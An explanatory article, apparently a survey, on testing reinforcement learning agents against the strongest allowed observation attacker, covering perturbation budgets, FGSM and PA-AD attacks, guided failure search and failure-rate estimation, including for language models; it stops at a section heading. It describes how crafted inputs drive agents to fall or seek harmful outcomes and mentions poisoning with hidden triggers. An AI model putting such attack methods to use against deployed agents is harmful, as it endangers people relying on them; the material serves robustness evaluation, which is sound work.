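# Testing the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Agents with the Strongest Attacker

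## Agents, attackers and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Such agents play video games, control robots and steer vehicles. An agent that scores well in ordinary tests can still fail when someone interferes with its observations or its environment. To measure an agent's robustness to such interference, researchers usually define what an attacker may do, search for the attacker that reduces the agent's reward the most, and report how the agent performs against it.

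### The task and the policy

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, makes a convenient running example. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and it moves by applying torque at the three joints between them. Its exact rules appear in Gymnasium's *Hopper* documentation; Gymnasium is an open-source library of standard reinforcement-learning tasks. Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has these parts:

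- States: the possible situations at one instant. Eleven numbers describe Hopper's, namely the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities.
- Actions: what the agent can do. Here an action is three torques, each between −1 and 1.
- Transitions: the probability P(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. For Hopper a physics simulator computes the next state.
- Rewards: a number R(s, a) for each step. Hopper earns 1 for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small charge for torque.
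- A starting distribution: Hopper begins upright, with a little random variation in its pose.
- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of its face value.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Many agents receive less than the full state. For example, a single frame of the video game Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so designers often supply the last few frames together. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the partially observable MDP as its general model, in which the agent acts on an observation of the state rather than the state itself.

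A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives a probability for every available action, or, if it is deterministic, a single action. In the agents discussed here the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. The networks can be small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, used two layers of 64 units each, which for Hopper comes to roughly five thousand weights between the eleven input numbers and the three torques. They trained each agent for two million steps, or about four and a half hours of simulated hopping. Training pushes the weights towards a higher expected return, which for a policy π is

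$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

The subscripts count the steps, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over all possible runs when the agent follows π. The same expected sum starting from a state s is the value of that state, V(s). If the first action a is also fixed, the sum is the action value, Q(s, a). Published scores are usually undiscounted totals over an episode. An agent's ordinary return is the total it earns with no attacker present.

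### What a return of a few thousand means

Most experiments on attacked agents use either Atari 2600 games or locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the Atari games, the agent observes images and chooses from a small set of joystick actions. In the locomotion tasks, it observes joint positions and velocities. Gymnasium's locomotion tasks include Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d.

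A Hopper episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which usually means a fall. The torque penalty cannot exceed 3 points per episode, so the return is nearly equal to the number of steps survived plus the sum of the speeds at each step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports an average return of 3,167 for a standard Hopper agent. In a full episode with that score, the agent earns 1,000 points for staying up and about 2,170 for speed, which means it averages 2.2 metres per second and travels about 17 metres. Gymnasium's reward threshold for the task, 3,800, corresponds to 2.8 metres per second.

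Low scores are harder to interpret. A robot can earn 1,000 by standing still for eight seconds, or by hopping at full speed and falling after 2.5 seconds. The lowest average score to which Sun and colleagues' attacks reduced their Hopper agent was 160, which means that the robot fell within about 1.3 seconds on average, unless it was travelling backwards.

Ant is a four-legged robot with eight joints. According to Gymnasium's *Ant* page, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a full episode runs for 50 seconds. The reward again combines 1 point per step for staying up with forward speed, but the torque penalty is heavy, at 4 points per step for full torque on all eight joints. Sun and colleagues report an ordinary return of 5,687 on an older version of the task. To reach that, an agent must average at least 4.7 metres per second and travel more than 230 metres. Ant returns can fall far below zero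 when wasted torque or backward travel outweighs the bonus for staying up, and Sun and colleagues drove their agent's return down to −2,580.

Atari scores have no common scale either. Pong scores run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21, while a good score is about 34 in Freeway and above 40,000 in RoadRunner. Interpreting a drop of 500 points therefore requires knowing the task and the agent's ordinary return.

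### Interference at test time

The agent under test, which the literature calls the victim, has finished learning. Its weights stay frozen throughout, so every attacker meets the same agent. The attacker is a procedure or a second trained policy that interferes in order to make the agent fail. In the most common arrangement it changes only what the agent observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this arrangement its standard form. A single step runs as follows:

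1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The attacker replaces the observation of s with another one, ν(s).
3. The agent picks its action from π(·|ν(s)), as if the false observation were true.
4. The environment computes the reward and the next state from the true s and the action taken.

The attacker changes the agent's observations but does not act on the robot directly. For example, Hopper's torso may be tilting forward while its network receives values for a slightly smaller tilt. If Hopper then falls, the fall results from the agent's own torques. Because the policy π and the attacker ν are both fixed, they combine into a single policy π∘ν, and the return under attack is J(π∘ν), computed with the same formula as before.

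An attacker free to substitute any observation at all would make the problem trivial, so Zhang and colleagues confine it to a perturbation set B(s), the observations it may show when the true state is s. The set usually takes its size from a budget ε:

$$B(s) = \{\tilde{s} : \|\tilde{s} - s\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon\}$$

The infinity norm measures the largest change to any single number. On Hopper the usual budget is 0.075, so all eleven inputs may shift at once by up to that amount, measured on the scale the network receives. The budget applies to each step separately, so an attacker that uses all of it has the full budget again at the next step, a hundredth of a second later. The allowed set consists of all attackers that respect the stated limits, which can also cover timing, knowledge of the network, or access to the agent's actions and surroundings.

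In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts on a running internal summary of past images. They froze the agent's weights and let the attacker alter only the incoming image, by at most 24 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. The attacker could not directly change the agent's actions, rewards, environment or internal summary, and had to finish each alteration before the next step began.

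The evaluations described here concern only test-time attacks, which interfere with a trained agent without changing its policy. Attacks during training change the policy the agent learns. Sun and colleagues call test-time attacks evasion and training-time attacks poisoning. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey many poisoning methods, including false rewards, altered transition rules and hidden triggers.

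### From image classifiers to policies

The idea came from computer vision. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an accurate image classifier fail with changes too small for a person to notice. Puzzled that a network that generalised so well could be confused so easily, they tentatively suggested that the harmful images lie close to practically every test image but are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to produce such images with little computation. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction.

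Researchers extended adversarial attacks to trained agents in early 2017. In January, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, disrupted the training of deep Q-networks, agents that learn action values. In February, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked finished policies by applying FGSM to every observation of agents trained with three different algorithms on four Atari games. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. That change is smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, and rounding to 8 bits would erase it. An attacker with that budget must therefore change the numbers as they enter the network, because changing the screen would not be enough.

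In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested whether random noise damages a Pong agent's play as much as FGSM perturbations of similar size. They added noise to every frame, drawn uniformly between 0 and a set maximum. Noise with a maximum of 0.02 hardly affected play, and a maximum of 0.05 ruined it. FGSM succeeded at 0.001, a twentieth of the noise level that had hardly any effect. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, and the noise could only brighten pixels whereas FGSM could also darken them. But those details can't easily explain such a wide gap.

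Kos and Song also tested how often the attacker has to act. Perturbing only every tenth frame, about 125 injections per episode, had little effect. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames between worked as well as computing one for every frame. They then used the agent's own value estimate to time the attack, perturbing only frames where the estimate indicated that the agent would score soon. This took about 120 injections per episode, nearly the same as perturbing every tenth frame, but did far more damage. The result has no counterpart in image classification, where a mistake on one picture does not affect the next.

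In their last experiment, they trained the agent further on frames disturbed with either random noise or FGSM. The agent became resistant to FGSM, even at strengths not used in this training. They tested no other attack on the retrained agents and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. Their plots of the agent's chosen action around a single frame give some support to this warning, because the regions belonging to different actions were fragmented before the extra training and appeared more fragmented after it.

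Random noise has stayed in use as a control. Sun and colleagues ran it on a wider set of tasks, with the averages below.

| Task | Observation | Budget ε | Ordinary return | Return under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (deep Q-network) | image | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 |
| Walker | 17 numbers | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 |
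| Ant | 111 numbers | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 |

In Pong, noise at the attack budget does not lower the agent's score, but a crafted attack of the same size lowered it from 21 to −21, the worst score possible. On Hopper and Walker, noise alone removes about a third of the return, so a large drop under attack on those two tasks is partly due to the size of the disturbance allowed, not to how well the attack is crafted.

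### Four meanings of "universal"

Writers on these attacks use the word "universal" for four different properties.

- Worst within the allowed set: no attacker that respects the same limits forces a lower expected return. Sun and colleagues define their "optimal" attacker this way, for one frozen policy and one budget.
- One perturbation for all inputs: the attacker computes a single pattern in advance and adds it to every observation. Tekgul and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trace the idea from image classifiers to earlier attacks on agents. When Wang and colleagues applied such a pattern to a DreamerV3 agent on a walking task, its return fell from 952 to 731.
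- One attacker for many agents or tasks: Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one Atari policy and used them to lower the score of another that they had trained separately for the same game.
- Able to induce any chosen behaviour: Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, train attackers to steer an agent towards conduct that people have picked out. In their illustration a coin-collecting robot walks into a bomb, where an ordinary attack would merely keep it from the coins.

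An attacker can have one of these properties and lack the others. For instance, a fixed pattern within the budget belongs to the allowed set, so it can do no more harm than the worst attacker in that set, and it will usually do less because it cannot respond to what is happening. Authors do not always distinguish the meanings. Bai and colleagues first use "universal and strong adversary" to mean one that reveals how an agent performs under any attack within given constraints, but a few paragraphs later the word refers to control over behaviour. One experiment can also involve two meanings. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), which studies robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, fits a single perturbation for all inputs to one policy, then checks whether it also defeats other policies trained independently with the same algorithm.

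## Why the strongest attacker sets the measure

### A claim about every allowed attacker

To call a Hopper agent robust to observation changes of up to 0.075 is to make a claim about every attacker that keeps within that limit. A single allowed attacker that topples the robot refutes the claim, however many others fail to. The number that belongs to the claim is therefore a minimum. With 𝒩 for the allowed set of attackers, the worst-case return is

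$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J(\pi \circ \nu)$$

An agent's expected return under the strongest attacker is the highest that an engineer can guarantee without knowing which allowed attacker will turn up. Sun and colleagues study the same quantity for a given agent and attack budget. They also show that a strongest attacker always exists for a frozen policy, at least in tasks with finitely many states. The same attacker is the most harmful from every state, but the proof does not make it easy to find.

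In practice evaluators try a handful of attackers and record the lowest return. Since the minimum runs over all allowed attackers, each one they try satisfies

$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \le J(\pi \circ \nu)$$

and so gives only an upper bound. Sun and colleagues' results on their standard Hopper agent, with the same budget throughout, show how loose such a bound can be. An attack that pushes the agent's choice of action as far as possible from its usual one left a return of 1,410. Another, which steers the agent towards actions with a low estimated value, left 794. SA-RL, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, left 636, and PA-AD, the attacker that Sun and colleagues introduced, left 160. An evaluator who had stopped at the first of these would have credited the agent with almost nine times the return that it keeps under the last. Even 160 is an upper bound. Apart from sampling error (each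 figure averages 50 episodes), a better search can only lower it.

The error from a weak attacker always makes the agent look more robust than it is, and running more episodes against the same attacker does not remove it. In ordinary testing, the average over random episodes may be too high or too low, and running more episodes shrinks the error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made this argument for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* and noted that it extends to reinforcement learning. They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured one "obscurity". A classifier can score well under attack because few harmful images exist near the test images, or because the attacker cannot find them. For instance, a defence may make the network's gradients useless to an attacker, which stops any attack that follows gradients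 but does not remove the harmful images.

To measure the gap, they attacked several published defences again with a method that needs no gradients. It nudges all pixels up or down at random, compares the network's output with its output for the opposite nudge, and estimates the slope from the difference. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75 per cent in its original evaluation to below 10 per cent. A second defence, which first removes noise from the image, fell from 75 per cent to zero. A network trained on adversarial images had originally scored only 47 per cent, but they found no sizeable gap there, so the lowest of the three original scores was the most trustworthy. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly show most papers proposing defences to be incorrect, and attributed much of this to the difficulty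 of evaluation. Some reinforcement learning agents described as robust have also fallen to later attackers.

### From "any attack" to one attacker

Bai and colleagues start from the same premise, and step from evaluating an agent under any attack within given constraints to the need for "a universal and strong adversary". For one agent the step is sound, because a return that survives the worst allowed attacker survives all the others. But the word "universal" invites a stronger reading, and the difference lies in the order of two phrases:

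- For every agent there is an attacker that no allowed attacker beats.
- There is an attacker that, for every agent, no allowed attacker beats.

Sun and colleagues' existence result implies the first statement but not the second. For example, an attacker that makes Hopper's torso look more upright than it is might cause a fall if the policy relies on the torso angle, but have little effect if the policy relies on velocities.

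The published results also count against the second statement, at least for the attack methods now in use. PA-AD was far stronger than SA-RL against the standard Hopper agent. But SA-RL was stronger against a Hopper agent that had trained with PA-AD as its opponent, cutting the return to 1,529, compared with 2,521 for PA-AD. SA-RL also did slightly better against the standard HalfCheetah agent. Andam and colleagues found the same pattern in the settings used to train an attacker. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were often ineffective against another, so an agent can look robust merely because nobody tuned the attacker for it. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the search for each agent, though an attack that worked best on an earlier agent is a reasonable place to start.

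Bai and colleagues' restatement also asks for more than the premise needs in another way. The claim of robustness requires only the value of the minimum, so a proved lower bound would settle the claim without anyone producing an attacker.

Bai and colleagues use the example of a coin-collecting robot to argue that reward is too coarse a proxy for safety. This is a fair objection to J, but it doesn't affect the argument for measuring against the strongest attacker. If the concern is collisions, the evaluator can replace the return with the probability of a collision and look for the allowed attacker that makes it largest. As with the return, any attacker tried gives a result at least as favourable to the agent as the strongest attacker would.

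Researchers do not always rank agents by how they perform against the strongest attacker. Sun and colleagues argue for the strongest adversary, but they mark as most robust the agent with the highest average return across five kinds of interference, including random noise. In each of their four locomotion tasks, the same agent ranks first by average and by minimum return, but the lower rankings can differ. On Walker, one robustly trained agent has a higher average than another (3,259 to 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 to 1,224).

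### How a guided search finds rare failures

Searching for the worst case is also useful when nobody is tampering with the agent. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studies an "attacker" that can choose only an episode's starting conditions, and only from those that occur in normal operation. Every failure it finds would therefore eventually occur in ordinary use.

Their starting point is how little random testing reveals about rare failures. If an agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n random episodes is

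$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If an agent fails with a small probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure is still 37 per cent after 1/p episodes and falls to 5 per cent after about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of p therefore takes on the order of 1/p episodes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to drive it for at least 100 million miles.

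They tested five agents in each of two simulated tasks. In the first, a humanoid starts each episode in a randomly drawn standing pose and has to stay standing, and a failure is a fall. In the second, a car drives round a randomly shaped track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, shown as the median over the five agents with the range in brackets.

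| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |

The humanoid agents had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. A team that ran as many random test episodes as training episodes would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of never seeing the median agent fall, and few teams test for that long. Random testing needed 77 hours of computing time to find a fall, while the guided search needed 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of preparation.

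The preparation is to train a failure predictor, a network f(x) that estimates the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. The search draws many starting conditions at random (10,000 for the humanoid), evaluates f on each, which takes little compute, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest value. If the agent survives, the search draws a new batch, which protects against a predictor that is wrong about the condition it rates highest. With a perfect predictor, the best plan would be to find the single worst condition and repeat it.

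The difficulty is in training f, because a finished agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes supplies almost no examples of falling. Uesato and colleagues took the examples from earlier in the agent's own training, when it was weaker and fell more often. For each training episode they had the starting condition, the outcome, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed all the time, and fitted the predictor to the rest. The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent find the same situations hard. In the ideal case the failure probability splits into two factors,

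$$f_*(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where θ describes the version of the agent. The network can learn g, the difficulty of each starting condition, from weak versions. It may get h badly wrong for the final version without harm, since h multiplies every condition equally and leaves their order unchanged.

A simpler search restarted the agent from every condition that had made it fail during training. On the humanoid, this search needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others.

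Finding a fall does not show how often the agent falls. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which over-samples the dangerous conditions and then discounts them. If p_X(x) is the normal probability of a starting condition and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate from n episodes is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

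where C_t is 1 if episode t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. A failure from a condition drawn a hundred times more often than normal counts for a hundredth. On average the estimate equals the true failure rate whatever q is, provided that q leaves out no condition from which the agent can fail. The choice of q affects only how widely single estimates scatter. The scatter is smallest when q is proportional to p_X(x) times the square root of the true failure probability, so they used the square root of f in its place.

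This method estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, after 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000. These reductions, 34-fold and 14-fold, are much smaller than in the search for a single failure because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion. If the predictor misses one kind, the estimate will usually be too low until a rare, heavily weighted failure corrects it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect a predictor trained on weaker agents to mostly overestimate risk. That helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictor will catch a failure the weaker agents never showed.

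### The case against the worst case

The worst-case return doesn't measure how likely the worst case is. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) gives two reasons to expect real attackers to be weaker. An attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere. The optimal attack is also hard to learn, particularly for an attacker with limited computing power or an inefficient algorithm. An agent built for the worst case can therefore be "overly cautious" and perform worse in ordinary use to guard against an attack that may never happen.

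Results on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, show how much the caution can reduce an agent's performance. The first three rows come from Sun and colleagues, and the last comes from Liu and colleagues.

| HalfCheetah agent | Ordinary return | Lowest return under the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7,117 | −660 |
| SA-PPO, penalised in training when small input changes alter its action | 3,632 | 2,512 |
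| PA-ATLA-PPO, trained in alternation with the PA-AD attacker | 6,289 | 3,840 |
| Adaptive agent with five policies | 7,095 | 4,411 |

Judged by the minimum, SA-PPO is much better than the standard agent. But if attacks arrive at full strength in some fraction of episodes and not at all in the rest, the standard agent earns more on average until that fraction passes 52 per cent. This supports the objection, and the last column alone does not show it. The table also partly answers the objection. PA-ATLA-PPO beats SA-PPO in both columns, so most of SA-PPO's caution came from the way it was trained, and the standard agent earns more than PA-ATLA-PPO on average only while attacks affect fewer than about 16 per cent of episodes.

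Liu and colleagues' own remedy is the adaptive agent in the last row. It prepares several policies in advance and, at test time, shifts towards whichever has been earning the most. They judge it by regret, which over T episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,J(\pi \circ \nu_t) - J(\pi_t \circ \nu_t)\,\big]$$

Here ν_t is the attacker in episode t, π_t is the policy the agent used, and Π is the set of policies it is compared with. The agent incurs no regret for a low return that no policy could have improved, but it incurs considerable regret for using a cautious policy when the attacker is weak or absent. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret on reasonable terms if Π contains every possible policy, so they use a small prepared set.

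Liu and colleagues measure shortfall instead of return, but their claim still covers the worst case because they want regret to stay low for every sequence of attackers. They also tested their agent against PA-AD, which they call the strongest attack available, and its high score there is a large part of their case. The comparison with the other rows in the table isn't quite even, since the adaptive agent could need up to 800 episodes against an unchanging attacker to settle on its best policy.

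*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) challenges the measure in a different way. Korkmaz altered the images that Atari agents receive by changing the brightness and contrast, blurring them, rotating them slightly, or shifting them by a pixel or two. These simple changes require no knowledge of the agent. In Riverraid, a rotation of 1.8 degrees removed 94 per cent of the attainable score, while an attack optimised against the agent removed 93 per cent. In JamesBond, a one-pixel shift removed 87 per cent and the optimised attack only 45. The gap in JamesBond probably reflects the weakness of the attack as much as the harm done by the shift, because the attack looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's current action and does not plan further ahead.

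More troubling, when Korkmaz varied the brightness, an agent trained to resist small pixel changes collapsed across a range of settings that hardly affected an ordinarily trained one. Korkmaz concludes that the effort to make agents robust has been misdirected, but the evidence is more mixed. At the fixed settings used in the first experiment, most alterations ruined all the agents, and blur ruined the ordinary BankHeist agent but left one of the adversarially trained agents almost untouched.

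Korkmaz's results show that a minimum holds only for the allowed set that was searched. Shifting an image by one pixel can change the values along the edge of an object by a hundred brightness levels, far outside any budget mentioned so far, so an agent may withstand every attacker within its budget and still fail when the camera moves. An evaluator can address this by adding shifts, rotations and lighting changes to the allowed set and searching that. The larger set takes more searching and lowers the minimum, and the evaluator has to decide which changes the agent should reasonably survive.

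### When to report a minimum and when a rate

The strongest reason to report the minimum is that it needs no probabilities. For any mixture D of allowed attackers, however often each one appears,

$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J(\pi \circ \nu) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim D}\big[J(\pi \circ \nu)\big]$$

The minimum is therefore the largest lower bound on the average that holds for every D. This matters most when the interference comes from someone who wants the agent to fail, because that person does not choose attacks at random. Once the attacker finds a weakness that random testing would reveal once in a million episodes, they can trigger it in every episode.

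In the humanoid experiment, the median agent falls once in 110,000 episodes when the starting pose is random. It falls about once in 33 when the guided search picks the pose, and once in 11 when Uesato and colleagues let the search consider ten times as many poses. An operator whose robot will encounter only poses that arise by chance should use the first figure. If an opponent can arrange the pose, even once in 11 is optimistic, because a better search would find worse poses.

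A failure rate is the right quantity when the conditions come from a distribution that the tester can sample and that does not react to the agent. The tester then wants to know how much risk remains, and a minimum would let one very unusual condition outweigh all the rest. Much of the recent work takes this route. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a network on a robot's successes and failures and use its risk scores to choose the terrain or the pushes that the robot practises on. They warn that the scores only rank risks and are not probabilities, so here too the tester must correct for the over-sampling before estimating a failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a sampler for language-model tests that repeatedly shifts towards the region where errors have occurred. The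 sampler keeps mixing in ordinary samples so that no single error can receive an enormous weight.

With language models, a rate is sometimes the only informative answer. A model that samples its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time gives some probability to almost any text, so it can nearly always produce a harmful one from a fixed prompt. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how often a failure occurs. They point out that finding a prompt that triggers a failure does not by itself show how frequent the failure is, and that with a billion users a one-in-a-billion failure will happen repeatedly. Their method alters the weights of a copy of the model until the event becomes common, samples from the copy, and multiplies each sample's contribution to the estimate by the ratio of its probability under the original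 to its probability under the copy. For test events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates are still rough. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95 per cent of estimates using 128 samples each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The measure combines an average with a worst case. J(π∘ν) averages over everything left to chance, such as the starting pose and the agent's own random choices, and the minimum is taken only over what the attacker controls. The evaluator has to decide which parts of the situation to leave to chance and which to give to the attacker.

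## What the attacker is allowed to do

The worst-case return is a minimum over the allowed set of attackers, so "strongest" has no meaning until someone fixes that set. Security researchers call the full statement of the limits a threat model. Loosening a limit enlarges the set. If 𝒩₁ is the set before the change and 𝒩₂ the larger set after it, then for every frozen policy π

$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}_2} J(\pi \circ \nu) \;\le\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}_1} J(\pi \circ \nu)$$

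because every attacker in the first set is still available in the second. The worst-case return can fall or stay where it was, but it cannot rise. If each set contains attackers that the other lacks, no inequality connects the two minima, and nobody can tell from them which of two agents is sturdier.

### What the attacker touches

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists four places where an attacker can interfere with the exchange between an agent and its environment.

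| Surface | What the attacker changes | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | what the agent receives | the agent's action, and through it the reward and the next state |
| Action | the action that reaches the environment | the reward and the next state |
| State | the true situation | the observation, the reward and the next state |
| Reward | the reward that the agent receives | nothing, if the agent is frozen and does not use rewards as an input |

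Reward attacks happen during training. In games with several players, an opponent can also attack the agent by making legal moves that change what it sees.

An observation attacker can force only actions that the policy would choose for some observation in B(s). If Hopper's network gives nearly the same torques for every observation within the budget, the attacker can do very little. An attacker that can overwrite the action freely can copy any observation attack, so the worst-case return under this attacker is no higher. In practice, researchers also cap action attacks, for instance by limiting how far the action can change. But a cap on torque and a cap on observations are in different units, and neither set of possible attacks contains the other.

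State attacks also differ in whether they change the agent's actual state or only its observation of that state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that a false GPS reading does not move the car. A gust of wind moves the car, but the agent may still observe its new position accurately. An agent that copes with one of these disturbances may fail under the other.

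### How large a change

If the size of its changes is unlimited, an observation attacker can show the agent the same observation at every step, so the agent learns nothing about its actual state. No agent can then guarantee a higher return than the best policy that ignores its observations, so testing against this attacker would favor agents that ignore their sensors. In Hopper, such an agent would choose torques without knowing whether the robot is upright. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, the attacker reduces the value of the ordinarily optimal policy to zero, while a policy that picks actions at random keeps a value of 50, half of what a reward of 1 at every step would bring.

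The perturbation set B(s) prevents this. It is usually a ball of radius ε around the true state, measured with one of the ℓp norms:

$$\|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, the p-norm is ordinary straight-line length. As p grows, it approaches the infinity norm. The same ε allows very different attacks under different norms. When all eleven of Hopper's inputs shift by the usual infinity-norm budget of 0.075, the change has a 2-norm of 0.25. Under a 2-norm budget of 0.075, an attacker that spreads its change evenly can shift each input by only 0.023. Two budgets can also each allow some changes that the other forbids. A 2-norm budget of 0.2 would let one Hopper input shift by 0.2, which the infinity-norm budget forbids, but would not let all eleven shift by 0.075.

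B(s) does not have to be a ball. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues' 2021 attacker could report only a cell next to the agent's true position. The agent's policy was optimal and stored in a table rather than a neural network, but the attacker still drove the agent into a trap repeatedly. Errors of a single cell were enough because the right move depended on the exact cell.

Raising ε can change how well a defence appears to work, as well as the agent's score. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to observations so that small crafted changes matter less. The defence improved performance under attack by 61 per cent on average at a 2-norm budget of 0.05, but by only 15 per cent at 0.2.

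### What ε means in real units

Sun and colleagues used a budget of 0.0002 for Pong, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image has 255 steps between black and white, so the budget is 0.0002 × 255, or about 0.05 of one grey level. For example, the network receives a pixel with the value 87 as 87/255, or 0.34118, and the attacker can raise this to 0.34138, which is 87.05 on the 8-bit scale. If any later software stores the image in 8 bits again, it rounds every pixel back to its original value, which removes the attack.

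Published budgets for Atari and other image tasks vary widely. Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels erases any change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is ten times the Pong budget, and 11 of the 13 combinations of agent and game in Sun and colleagues' Atari experiments had budgets below it.

| Study | ε on the 0–1 scale | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|
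| Sun and colleagues, Pong | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues, lowest budget discussed earlier | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 0.0039 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, DreamerV3 | 0.094 | 24 |

Like Huang and colleagues' attacker, the Pong attacker has to change the numbers after the last rounding step. Its success shows how sensitive the network is, but it is poor evidence that an attacker who can tamper only with the screen or the camera would also succeed.

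For the MuJoCo robots, Zhang and colleagues apply the norm to normalised states, not to metres and radians. Training code of this kind usually normalises each input by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. On that scale, the budget of 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah lets the attacker shift every input by up to 15 per cent of its standard deviation. If a joint's speed had a standard deviation of 4 radians per second, the attacker could misreport it by up to 0.6 radians per second. If the torso's height had a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, the limit would be 6 millimetres. If the budgets were in raw units instead, Hopper's 0.075 would let the attacker misreport its tilt by up to 4.3 degrees, more than a third of the tilt that ends the episode.

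Each agent's running statistics come from its own experience, so two Ant agents tested at 0.15 may face different physical disturbances. The agent whose movements varied more in training faces the larger ones. An evaluator can avoid this by converting the budget into physical units for each input.

Budgets also differ between papers on the same task. Zhang and colleagues' best attack in 2020 reduced a standard Ant agent's return to 142 at a budget of 0.2, while Sun and colleagues' best attack reduced another's to −2,580 at 0.15. The first agent's higher return under a larger budget does not show that it was more robust. The agents were trained with different algorithms, their returns without an attack were 1,487 and 5,687, and Sun and colleagues had a stronger attack available.

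### When the attacker may act

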